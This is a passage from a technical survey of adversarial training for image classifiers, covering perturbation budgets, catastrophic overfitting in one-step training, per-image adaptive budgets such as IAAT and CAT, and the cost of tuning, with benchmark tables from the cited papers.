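The constants A and B measure how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. Ordinary training has only the first term, so a tiny change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. Adversarial training adds the second term, which does not shrink with the change in the weights, because even a tiny change can move the worst attack to a different part of the ball, up to 2ε away. The updates may therefore stay large and erratic near a minimum, where they would normally shrink.

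This is only an upper bound, so Liu and colleagues also measured the gradients of CIFAR-10 networks trained at budgets from 0 to 8/255. In the first 2,000 updates, networks trained with larger budgets had smaller gradients, their weights moved less, and their training error fell more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, the gradients were almost zero in ordinary training and grew with the budget. The loss also curved more sharply around the final weights when the budget was larger.

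The experiments tested whether shifting attacks were responsible by moving the trained weights slightly in opposite directions and comparing the resulting attacks. The attacks hardly changed along a random direction, but along the direction of sharpest curvature they changed a lot and the robust error rose steeply. This is good evidence that shifting attacks are responsible, although the experiments only covered budgets up to 8/255.

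Small networks can also fail completely. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative. Adversarial training favours units that always output zero, because an attack can't change their output. If every unit in a layer does this, no gradient reaches the earlier layers and the network gives the same answer for every input. Liu and colleagues saw this mostly in narrow networks trained with large budgets.

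### Raising the budget gradually

One remedy is to start with a budget of zero and raise it during training. Liu and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a final budget of 0.4. Raising the budget gradually, rather than keeping it constant, increased clean accuracy from 98.4% to 98.9% and robust accuracy under Square Attack from 80.4% to 83.2%. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates.

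On CIFAR-10 they divided 200 epochs into three periods and repeated the rise in the budget in each, restarting the learning rate as well. They then combined the predictions of the three models saved at the end of each period, one per period. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under the self-adjusting PGD attack from AutoAttack.

| Budget during training | Models combined | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
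|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| Gradual rise | 1 | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| Constant, with learning-rate restarts | 3 | 79.0% | 49.7% |
| Repeated rise, with learning-rate restarts | 3 | 79.7% | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement in robustness came from restarting the learning rate and combining models. Repeatedly raising the budget added only about half a point. It helped another network, VGG, much more, raising the combined models' clean accuracy from 71.7% to 78.1% and slightly improving their robustness. Some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training is therefore due to poor optimisation, even at a budget of 8/255.

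### Starting from a robust model

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) trained a network on MNIST from random weights and found that the training loss barely fell at budgets above about 0.35. Changing the network, the optimiser, the learning rate or the attack settings didn't solve the problem.

They then took a network trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. It reached 98% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy at 0.4, compared with 15% robust accuracy for a network trained only at 0.3. Raising the budget by 0.01 per epoch worked about as well, reaching 91% robust accuracy. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work, so the initial weights apparently had to be somewhat robust already.

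The network and the task were the same in both cases, so weights with a low loss existed, but training from random weights failed to find them. The stall also depends on the training setup, since Liu and colleagues successfully trained a network from random weights at a constant budget of 0.4.

To find out why training fails at large budgets, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from the initial to the final weights. When training started from random weights, the loss formed a simple valley at small budgets but not at large ones. When training at a large budget started from weights already trained at a smaller one, the loss was close to a simple valley. The loss at the smaller budget also stayed low along the whole line, which suggests that training only had to search among weights that were already fairly robust.

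On CIFAR-10 they started from a ResNet-50 trained at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under 200 steps of PGD.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 | Robust accuracy, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

At 16/255, the warm start gave 10 points more clean accuracy than Addepalli and colleagues got from ordinary PGD training, and somewhat higher robust accuracy. Some of that difference may come from the larger network and the weaker test attack. Gradually raising the budget from zero didn't work for Shaeiri and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but it worked for Addepalli's and Liu's groups, so the details of the schedule seem to matter.

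At 32/255, the warm start lowered the training loss, but the resulting model had only 16% robust accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of the problem is probably the task itself, because changes of this size often alter what an image shows. But the model had only five epochs to adapt to a budget four times as large, so the results don't show how well the best possible classifier would do.

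### A budget that no training method can handle

On MNIST, the task itself limits robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, because the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

The best possible robust accuracy can fall abruptly as the budget grows. Shaeiri and colleagues prove this for an idealised dataset with two equally common classes in which every feature has one of two values, like a black or white pixel. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes small changes, as in Nakkiran's example, so the best robust accuracy equals the best clean accuracy until the budget reaches half the distance between the two values. It then drops to 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

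Yet when Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.5, starting from one trained at 0.3, they measured 80% robust accuracy. A PGD attack with 1,000 smaller steps reduced this to 30%, and one that used the gradient instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. True robust accuracy at 0.5 cannot be as high as 14%, so even the strongest attack missed some successful perturbations. The network had learned to block the attack used in training without becoming robust.

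Stronger attacks did not significantly change the accuracy of the network trained at 0.4, so its 90% accuracy is more credible. However, that figure counts the original label as correct, even though people often see a different digit after changes of 0.4.

### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

If the training attack takes only one step, a network can learn to block it at much smaller budgets. One-step training is popular because it takes little compute. Teymourian and colleagues count two forward and two backward passes through the network per batch, compared with eleven of each for ten-step PGD. But during one-step training, robustness to multi-step attacks can suddenly fall to nearly zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, a slower decline late in training that also affects multi-step methods.

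Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a collapse in robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The model remained robust to the one-step attack, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have missed the collapse.

A collapsed model's errors can look very strange. Teymourian and colleagues trained a model with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 and tested it at other budgets:

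| Test budget | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% |

The model does far better against a one-step attack of 5/255 than against a smaller one of 3/255. It has learned to classify the points where the training attack tends to land, but not the points between those and the original input. PGD finds these points because it takes smaller steps.

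### Why larger budgets make collapse more likely

A one-step attack assumes that the loss rises in a straight line. If the loss curves downwards, a long step can go past the peak. For example, if the loss follows a parabola that peaks 5/255 from the clean image, a step of 8/255 still achieves 64% of the greatest possible increase. A step of 16/255 leaves the loss lower than it started, making the image easier to classify.

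*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* calls these abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few of them appear before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues argue that training on them distorts the loss further, which produces more of them. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, where after a collapse at 8/255 the attack corrected most of the model's mistakes on clean images.

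Another explanation is that collapsed models recognise class-specific patterns in the perturbations, much as a model with a backdoor recognises a planted trigger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They studied training at 16/255 with FGSM-RS, which starts its single step from a random point. At its most robust, the model had 54.69% clean accuracy and 26.01% accuracy under ten-step PGD. By the end of training, these figures were 80.80% and 0.00%.

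Teymourian and colleagues give the clearest comparison across budgets. They trained with several one-step methods on CIFAR-10, and two of the methods, ATAS and MultiGrad, collapsed at larger budgets. ATAS takes shorter steps for images with large gradients. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starting points and changes only the pixels where all three gradients have the same sign.

| Training budget | ATAS, clean | ATAS, PGD | MultiGrad, clean | MultiGrad, PGD |
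|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.63% | 61.53% | 87.56% | 66.49% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 41.91% | 80.64% | 48.22% |
| 12/255 | 86.89% | 12.08% | 73.50% | 36.65% |
| 16/255 | 83.89% | 8.86% | 74.87% | 0.00% |

These figures are averages over three runs. For ATAS at 12/255, the standard deviation of the PGD accuracy was 9.6 points, so chance strongly affected how badly a run failed. MultiGrad showed no sign of failure at 12/255 but lost all its robustness at 16/255, so a method that works at the usual budget may fail at a larger one.

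### Preventing collapse

Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM adds noise of up to twice the budget and still avoided collapse at 16/255 in the same experiments. Teymourian and colleagues think variety matters more, because the model can't just memorise where the attack lands if it lands in a different place each time.

Other methods change the loss or the weights. The regulariser AAER penalises abnormal adversarial examples directly. Zhao and colleagues penalise weights that lie far from their layer's average. They also tried retraining collapsed models on clean images, but the models recovered only temporarily.

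Pan instead resets the weights to a running average of their recent values whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. The average changes slowly, and in the collapse described above it kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan's training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none with them. The resets failed with plain one-step training, in which the average also drifts. The tests covered only a perturbation budget of 8/255.

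SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues published in June 2026, adjusts the attack before a collapse can occur. It measures how steeply the loss rises in the direction of the attack, both before and after the step. Let v be the slope after the step divided by the slope before it. If the loss is a straight line, v = 1. If the slope falls steadily over a step of size s, it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at a distance of

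s/(1 − v).

SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches, replaces s with a constant of 0.02 and caps the result at twice the budget. For each pixel value, it then draws a random step between zero and this limit. For example, if v = 0.75, the formula gives 0.08, or about 20/255. With a budget of 8/255, the cap lowers the limit to 16/255. With a budget of 16/255, the cap is 32/255, so the limit stays at about 20/255. Training already computes the necessary gradients, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

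The same gradients can give an early warning. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient's direction before and after the step. In one run, the two directions began to diverge about 50 batches before the model's accuracy under one-step attacks began to diverge from its accuracy under PGD attacks.

SORA did not collapse at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its step limit stayed at the cap for almost all of training, so the random step sizes probably accounted for most of the benefit there. Adjusting the limit mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where accuracy under PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the adjustment.

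Multi-step training is still safer when a developer has the compute for it. On PathMNIST at 8/255, ten-step PGD training reached 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for SORA and 1.90% for N-FGSM. Preventing collapse also does not recover the clean accuracy lost at a large budget. At 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy was 16 points below that of ATAS, which had lost most of its robustness.

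## Why is finding a good budget expensive, and can it be set automatically?

Finding a good perturbation budget takes a lot of compute because each candidate needs its own adversarial training run, which uses about ten times as much as ordinary training. No simple rule predicts the best value. Some methods set the budget automatically, usually a different one for each image, but they add settings that also need tuning. Where AutoAttack results exist for these methods, the gains are small at best.

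### What a search costs

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network per update. PGD training adds another forward and backward pass for every attack step, because each step needs a new gradient. With K steps, an update takes about K + 1 times as much computation, so one ten-step training run takes about as much as 11 ordinary runs.

Suppose a developer tries eight budgets and trains three models at each, with different random starting weights, to average out chance. The search then costs as much as

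8 × 3 × 11 = 264 ordinary training runs.

Trying three learning rates and four TRADES weights at every budget would raise this to 3,168.

For small images, the search is manageable. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in about an hour and a half, using 32 cores of Google's machine-learning chips. A search of 24 such runs would take about 36 hours. Their largest network took about 4 hours to reach its best accuracy, so the same search would take about four days.

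ImageNet requires far more compute. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, used 30 attack steps per update. At that setting, 24 runs take as much compute as 744 ordinary ones. Their ResNet-50 took 92 hours to train on 64 GPUs, or about 5,900 GPU-hours. Twenty-four such runs would take about 141,000 GPU-hours, though their method adds some attack steps that training with a fixed budget doesn't need.

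Testing also adds computation. The final test that Gowal and colleagues used takes up to 3,000 gradient steps per image. If the model withstands every attack on half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, those images alone need 15 million steps, about as much computation as 27 epochs of ten-step training. Their full training runs lasted 200 epochs.

Even three models per budget may be too few to tell whether a small difference in clean accuracy between neighbouring budgets is real. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same network ten times at 8/255, robust accuracy was 50.80% ± 0.23 and clean accuracy was 84.85% ± 1.20. If those ranges are standard deviations, the average clean accuracies of two groups of three models could easily differ by 1 or 2 points through chance.

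Some researchers who need a robust model don't fine-tune its settings. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with default settings to generate and edit images. Its ImageNet model was only 45% accurate but still produced realistic images. The default settings were reasonable for that purpose, but someone who needs an accurate classifier can't ignore such a large loss of accuracy.

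### Why one model's trade-off does not carry over to another

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the training method, the data and the other settings. A developer could avoid most of this work by reusing the budget that worked best for someone else, but it may not be the best one for their own model.

In Teymourian and colleagues' tests of fast methods, the choice of method affected clean accuracy more at larger training budgets. SORA's clean accuracy was less than 1 point higher than N-FGSM's at 4/255 and 8/255, 2.8 points higher at 12/255 and 6.5 points higher at 16/255. The two methods also had almost the same robust accuracy at 8/255, so a developer who compared them only at that budget would not have seen that they differ at 16/255.

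Raising the budget ε without changing the attack's step size or number of steps also makes the attack less thorough relative to the space it has to search. In K steps of size η, PGD can move a pixel value by at most Kη, so ten steps of 2/255 can move it by up to 20/255. That is enough to cross the whole permitted range when ε is 8/255, because the range is 16/255 wide. When ε is 16/255, the range is 32/255 wide and the same attack can't cross it.

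Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, found that the number of steps made little difference at a budget of 8/255. Seven steps of 2/255 gave 88.0% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, while two steps of 8/255 gave 88.2% and 46.2%. But with a single step and budgets of 12/255 or 16/255, the networks learned to block the training attack without becoming robust. Wang and Zhang had to switch to two steps for ImageNet at 16/255.

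A learning rate that works at a budget of 8/255 may be wrong at 16/255, because large budgets shrink the gradients early in training and make the updates more erratic later.

With TRADES, raising either the budget ε or the weight β usually trades clean accuracy for robustness, so their effects partly overlap. Gowal and colleagues got 83.60% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy with ordinary PGD training at ε = 9.6/255, and 82.74% and 51.91% with TRADES at ε = 8/255. They saw no similar benefit from raising ε with TRADES, possibly because β was already controlling the trade-off. The best ε therefore depends on β, and a developer who tunes them one at a time may miss the best pair.

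### Should the training budget equal the test budget?

Training at the budget the model will face in testing is a sensible starting point, but the best training budget can be smaller or larger.

Wang and Zhang trained networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 levels out of 255 and tested them all at 8/255. Their method uses a single attack step towards the most likely wrong class. It also moves some of the probability in the training labels from the true class to the others. The network trained at 4/255 was the most robust, and training at 4/255 also beat training at 8/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

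Gowal and colleagues instead trained with ten-step PGD and a budget slightly above the test budget. They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images. The table shows both groups' results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, one step | 4/255 | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Wang and Zhang, one step | 8/255 | 90.8% | 51.7% |
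| Gowal and colleagues, ten steps | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Gowal and colleagues, ten steps | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% |
| Gowal and colleagues, ten steps | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| The same with extra images | 8/255 | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| The same with extra images | 8.8/255 | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| The same with extra images | 9.6/255 | 89.39% | 58.77% |

Without extra images, the larger budgets added about 1 point of robust accuracy, well beyond the variation between runs. With extra images, the gain was only about 0.4 points and could be due to chance, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. So a budget that helps with one training set may not be worth using with another.

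The two groups' robust accuracies are not directly comparable because they used different attacks. Gowal and colleagues combined the strongest parts of AutoAttack with another strong attack. For the figures in the table, Wang and Zhang used 200 steps of PGD with the C&W loss, which compares the score of the true class with the highest score of any other class. Wang and Zhang's figures are probably too high. With longer training, their 4/255 model had 66.9% accuracy under 20 steps of ordinary PGD, 64.2% under 20 steps with the C&W loss and 60.3% under 200 steps with that loss. A standard PGD-trained model stayed between 47% and 49% under all three attacks. Because the 4/255 model's accuracy depends so much on the attack, a more varied test such as AutoAttack may lower it further and could change which budget looks best.

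A third comparison supports the obvious rule. *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and tested it at 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% in every case, but on test images it fell from 69.79% to 69.06% and then 66.04% as the training budget grew. Robustness therefore generalized less well to new images at the larger budgets.

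The results at 16/255 are also inconsistent. In the tests by Addepalli and colleagues described earlier, PGD training gave more robustness to 16/255 attacks with a training budget of 16/255, while TRADES did better with 8/255.

Some ways to search take less compute, but each has a drawback. Running the 24 trials with a one-step method would take about as much compute as 48 ordinary training runs, instead of 264. But one-step training fails more easily at large budgets, so the best budget for it may be too small for PGD training.

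A better option may be to train one model at a small budget and then raise the budget in stages, saving and testing a copy at each stage. Shaeiri and colleagues moved a CIFAR-10 model from 8/255 to 16/255 in only five more epochs. If five epochs were enough for every stage, eight budgets would take about 235 epochs instead of 1,600. The saved copies might not match models trained in full at each budget, but they should at least show which budgets are worth a full run.

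### Raising and lowering each image's budget

Because some images change class under much smaller perturbations than others, as described earlier, several methods give each image its own budget.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) describes an early method for setting the budget separately for each image. Training starts with a minimum budget and multiplies it by a constant until an attack succeeds or the budget reaches a maximum. The aim is to avoid a sharp drop in robustness just beyond a fixed training budget, without training on attacks that the model can't possibly withstand. The developer has to choose a minimum, a maximum and a growth factor instead of a single budget.

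Balaji and colleagues' method, instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), remembers a budget for each image from one epoch to the next. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. For the first 5 or 10 epochs, every image has a budget of 8/255. Without this warm-up, the untrained model's random answers would make the budgets shrink rapidly.
2. After that, the method attacks each image with its remembered budget plus 1.9/255. If the model still answers correctly, this larger value becomes the target.
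3. If the model fails, the method attacks again with the remembered budget. The target is the remembered budget if the model now answers correctly, and 1.9/255 less if it doesn't.
4. The remembered budget moves one-tenth of the way to the target.
5. The method attacks the image once more, within the new budget, and trains the model on the result. If the model misclassifies an image even without an attack, it trains on the clean version instead.

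For example, an image's budget rises from 8/255 to 8.19/255 if the model withstands an attack of 9.9/255. If the model fails at both 9.9/255 and 8/255, the budget drops to 7.81/255. At this rate, the budget takes about 42 epochs of repeated failure to fall from 8/255 to zero. The average budget settled at around 11/255. Images with small budgets often looked ambiguous to people too.

The table compares IAAT with training at a fixed budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured at 8/255 under 1,000 steps of PGD.

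| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed budget | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed budget | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points, and robust accuracy changed by less than 3 points. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 lost about one-seventh of its robust accuracy, though Balaji and colleagues call the robustness losses on that dataset marginal. IAAT also had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of the models they trained at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. This comparison is fair because a smaller fixed budget would also have raised clean accuracy.

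Balaji and colleagues' results warrant caution, partly because they did not use AutoAttack. For the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, accuracy under direct attacks rose, but accuracy under attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the model fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. Their paper also gives two values for that model's clean accuracy, 91.34% and 90.67%.

### What happens at 16/255 on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with adversarial training at a fixed budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. Both rows in each pair come from the same type of network.

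| Network and method | Clean | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 12/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fixed budget | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| ResNet-50, IAAT | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |
| ResNet-152, fixed budget | 57.26% | 56.77% | 54.75% | 49.86% | 40.40% |
| ResNet-152, IAAT | 67.44% | 65.97% | 59.28% | 45.01% | 27.85% |

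IAAT had 10 to 12 points more clean accuracy and was more robust at 4/255 and 8/255. But it was less robust at 12/255, and at 16/255 its robust accuracy was about 13 points lower, a loss of about a third. Lowering the budgets of difficult images improved performance against small attacks but worsened it against large ones.

One would expect the same result from a smaller fixed budget. Balaji and colleagues did not train an ImageNet model at a fixed 8/255 or 12/255, so the comparison doesn't show that varying the budget between images caused the result.

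The robust accuracies in this table are much higher than they would be under an ordinary attack, because each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class out of nearly 1,000, which is much harder than producing any wrong class. Wang and Zhang used both kinds of attack on another group's ResNet-152, which had been trained at 16/255 against random targets. Its accuracy under 100-step attacks was 41.7% with random targets and 7.3% when any wrong class counted.

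### The compute and settings that IAAT adds

IAAT runs one or two attacks to choose each image's budget and another to create the training example. With ten steps per attack, an update takes roughly 21 to 31 forward and backward passes, compared with 11 at a fixed budget, so IAAT needs two to three times as much compute. It saves compute only if it replaces more than two or three fixed-budget runs. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues reduced the extra compute by using a ten-step attack to choose the budget and a 30-step attack for training.

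IAAT also adds settings for the length and budget of the warm-up, the size of each change and how fast the remembered budget moves. On ImageNet, it also used a minimum budget of 4/255, and the warm-up lasted 30 epochs at 16/255.

Adding the warm-up lowered the CIFAR-100 WideResNet's clean accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80% and raised its robust accuracy from 13.71% to 24.36%. The warm-up thus controls the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that the fixed budget did, so a developer who wants a particular balance may still have to train several models.

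### Other ways to adapt the budget

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. The size of this perturbation is the image's margin, or its distance from the decision boundary. If the model classifies the clean image correctly, MMA trains it on the image perturbed by about that distance, which pushes the boundary further away. Otherwise, MMA trains it on the clean image. Each image's budget grows as the model improves. Searching for every image's margin adds computation, and MMA still needs a maximum budget to stop margins from growing too far.

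CAT, or customized adversarial training, uses a rule that takes less computation. Every image starts with a budget of zero. Each time an image comes up in training, CAT attacks it with a budget 0.005 (about 1.3/255) larger than its current one. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger budget, up to a maximum of 8/255. Otherwise, its budget stays the same. Unlike IAAT, CAT never lowers a budget, even if the model later stops withstanding attacks of that size.

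CAT trains the model on the attacked image it used to test the budget, so it needs no extra attacks. It also changes the labels. With its standard settings, the label for an image at the maximum budget gives 69% of the probability to the true class and spreads the other 31% randomly over all the classes.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet trained with CAT reached 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The PGD figure is too high to trust without stronger tests. In the same year, Gowal and colleagues set a record of 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra images, and a model trained on 300 million synthetic images reached 73.71% only years later. CAT's accuracy fell to 61.88% when the attack used the C&W loss. A second version of CAT, which included a similar loss in training, kept 71.67% under that attack, but it may have learned to resist only the two attacks used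 in the test.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against C&W. They also found that neither adaptive budgets nor softened labels alone significantly improved robust accuracy over standard adversarial training. Most of CAT's reported gain appeared only when they combined the two. Without AutoAttack results, it is hard to tell how much of that gain is real robustness.

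Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020) also found in *Blind Adversarial Training* that results were very sensitive to the choice of a fixed budget. Their method uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that just crosses the decision boundary. The method shortens any change larger than the current average to that average, then multiplies every change by 0.9. If three images need changes of size 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4, the average is 0.8, so the training changes have sizes 0.36, 0.54 and 0.72. This removes the fixed budget but adds the scaling factor of 0.9. Xie and colleagues tested the method on small networks and did not use AutoAttack.

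*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) calculates a weighted budget for each image, a method that can be combined with any form of adversarial training. Some images get larger budgets than usual, which could make early training unstable, so the first epochs use half the normal budget for every image. The developer still has to choose the normal budget and when to switch to the weighted ones.

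### Images close to the decision boundary

Researchers disagree about how training should treat images that the model barely classifies correctly. MMA and IAAT give them smaller perturbations. Two other methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, give them more weight in the training loss, on the theory that they most affect the decision boundary.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested how much these images matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and counted an image as near the boundary if the model classified it correctly but an attack of only 0.8/255 could change its prediction. They then reduced the training perturbation for these images to 0.8/255 or to zero and kept 8/255 for the rest.

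Changing the perturbation size for the most fragile images, those closest to the decision boundary, hardly affected robust accuracy, but a small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation for all the images farther from the boundary instead made robust accuracy fall sharply. This suggests that using the full budget on the most fragile images lowers clean accuracy and adds almost no robustness.

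If so, a developer may not need to find an exact budget for each of these images, because one small fixed value works. But the result covers only images whose predicted label an attack of 0.8/255 can change. IAAT also adjusts budgets for many images with much larger margins, and the experiment does not show whether those adjustments matter. The experiment also tested only a training budget of 8/255, and at 16/255 more images might be too fragile for the full budget.

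Wang and colleagues built a training method, RAAT, on this result. It uses one-tenth of the budget for images near the boundary and the full budget for the rest. It also makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, attacks both and blends the attacked copies. The model is trained so that its prediction for the blended image matches its predictions for the two clean copies, blended in the same proportions. This helps its output change smoothly as the input changes.

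The gains under AutoAttack at 8/255 are real but small:

| Dataset and network | PGD training, clean | RAAT, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack | RAAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 87.54% | 50.96% | 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% | 58.53% | 25.02% | 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% | 59.89% | 27.27% | 27.81% |

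Much of the improvement may come from the blending. An earlier method, Cons-AT, also trains the model to make consistent predictions on two copies of an image but does not reduce any budgets. It scored within 0.3 points of RAAT on both measures for both ResNet-18 models. However, Wang and colleagues found that each of RAAT's two parts helped on its own.

They also compared RAAT with earlier methods on a similar network, PreActResNet-18, this time adding RAAT to ReBAT, a strong recent method. Many of the other figures come from earlier papers, so some differences may be due to the training setup. The first row shows ordinary PGD training with a running average of the model's weights.

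| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| MMA | 85.50% | 37.20% | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| GAIRAT | 78.70% | 37.70% | 52.00% | 19.80% |
| MAIL | 79.50% | 39.60% | 46.50% | 16.70% |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
| ReBAT with RAAT | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

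MMA gained 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy over PGD training with weight averaging but lost 7 to 13 points of robust accuracy, which is a poor trade for most purposes. GAIRAT and MAIL were worse on both measures. Weight averaging is far simpler than any of these three methods and seems a better use of a developer's time.

RAAT also takes more computation than ordinary PGD training, because its loss uses up to four attacked versions of each image instead of one. It adds a cutoff for images near the boundary, a weight for the blending term and a setting that controls the proportions of the blend. Wang and colleagues used the same values throughout, which suggests that these settings don't need a new search for every dataset. But RAAT doesn't set the overall budget, so a developer who doesn't know whether to train at 8/255 or 12/255 still has to try both.

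### Choosing the trade-off after training

Another way to avoid repeated training is to build one model whose trade-off the user can change later. Once-for-All Adversarial Training, a method from 2020, does this with a weight λ between 0 and 1. Its training loss is

(1 − λ) × loss on the clean image + λ × loss on the attacked image.

Normally λ is fixed during training, so each value requires a separate model. Once-for-All instead varies λ during training and gives it to the network as an extra input, which adjusts the network's internal signals. The user can then set λ near 0 for high clean accuracy or near 1 for more robustness, without retraining.

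This could replace much of the search over a weight such as the one in TRADES. One training run could replace five runs with different weights, for example, although each value of λ still needs its own robustness test. It does not replace the search over budgets, because the attacks in training use the same ε for every λ. A model trained this way at 8/255 lets the user choose how heavily to weight robustness at 8/255, but it never trains on the larger perturbations that a budget of 16/255 would allow.

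## Why can robust learning need more examples than ordinary learning?

A model trained on limited data estimates each feature's usefulness with some random error. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel out, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. A robust classifier therefore often needs more examples than an ordinary one to reach the same error rate, and the difference grows with the perturbation budget. For some kinds of data, however, there is no difference.

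Results from Yang and colleagues showed that CIFAR-10 networks can be far more robust on their training images than on new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) reports that the standard PGD method gives a robust accuracy of about 96% on training images but only about 47% on test images, although such a network still classifies about 87% of clean test images correctly.

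### Two normally distributed classes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same difference in very simple data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d features. The features follow a normal distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ. The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples. The typical entry of θ is about 1, and σ equals d^(1/4) up to a constant factor.

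The simplest method multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), a single example is very likely to give a clean error of at most 1%. To get the robust error down to 1% against an ℓ∞ attacker, the same method needs

- one example, if ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4
- a number of order ε²√d, if ε is between that value and 1/4.

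Very small budgets therefore need no extra data. Above the threshold, doubling the budget quadruples the number of examples that this guarantee requires.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better. If n is below order ε²√d/log d, every learning method has an expected robust error of almost 50% when θ is drawn at random, which is about the same as guessing. So for a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly with √d, while ordinary learning needs only one example.

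### How errors in the weights help the attacker

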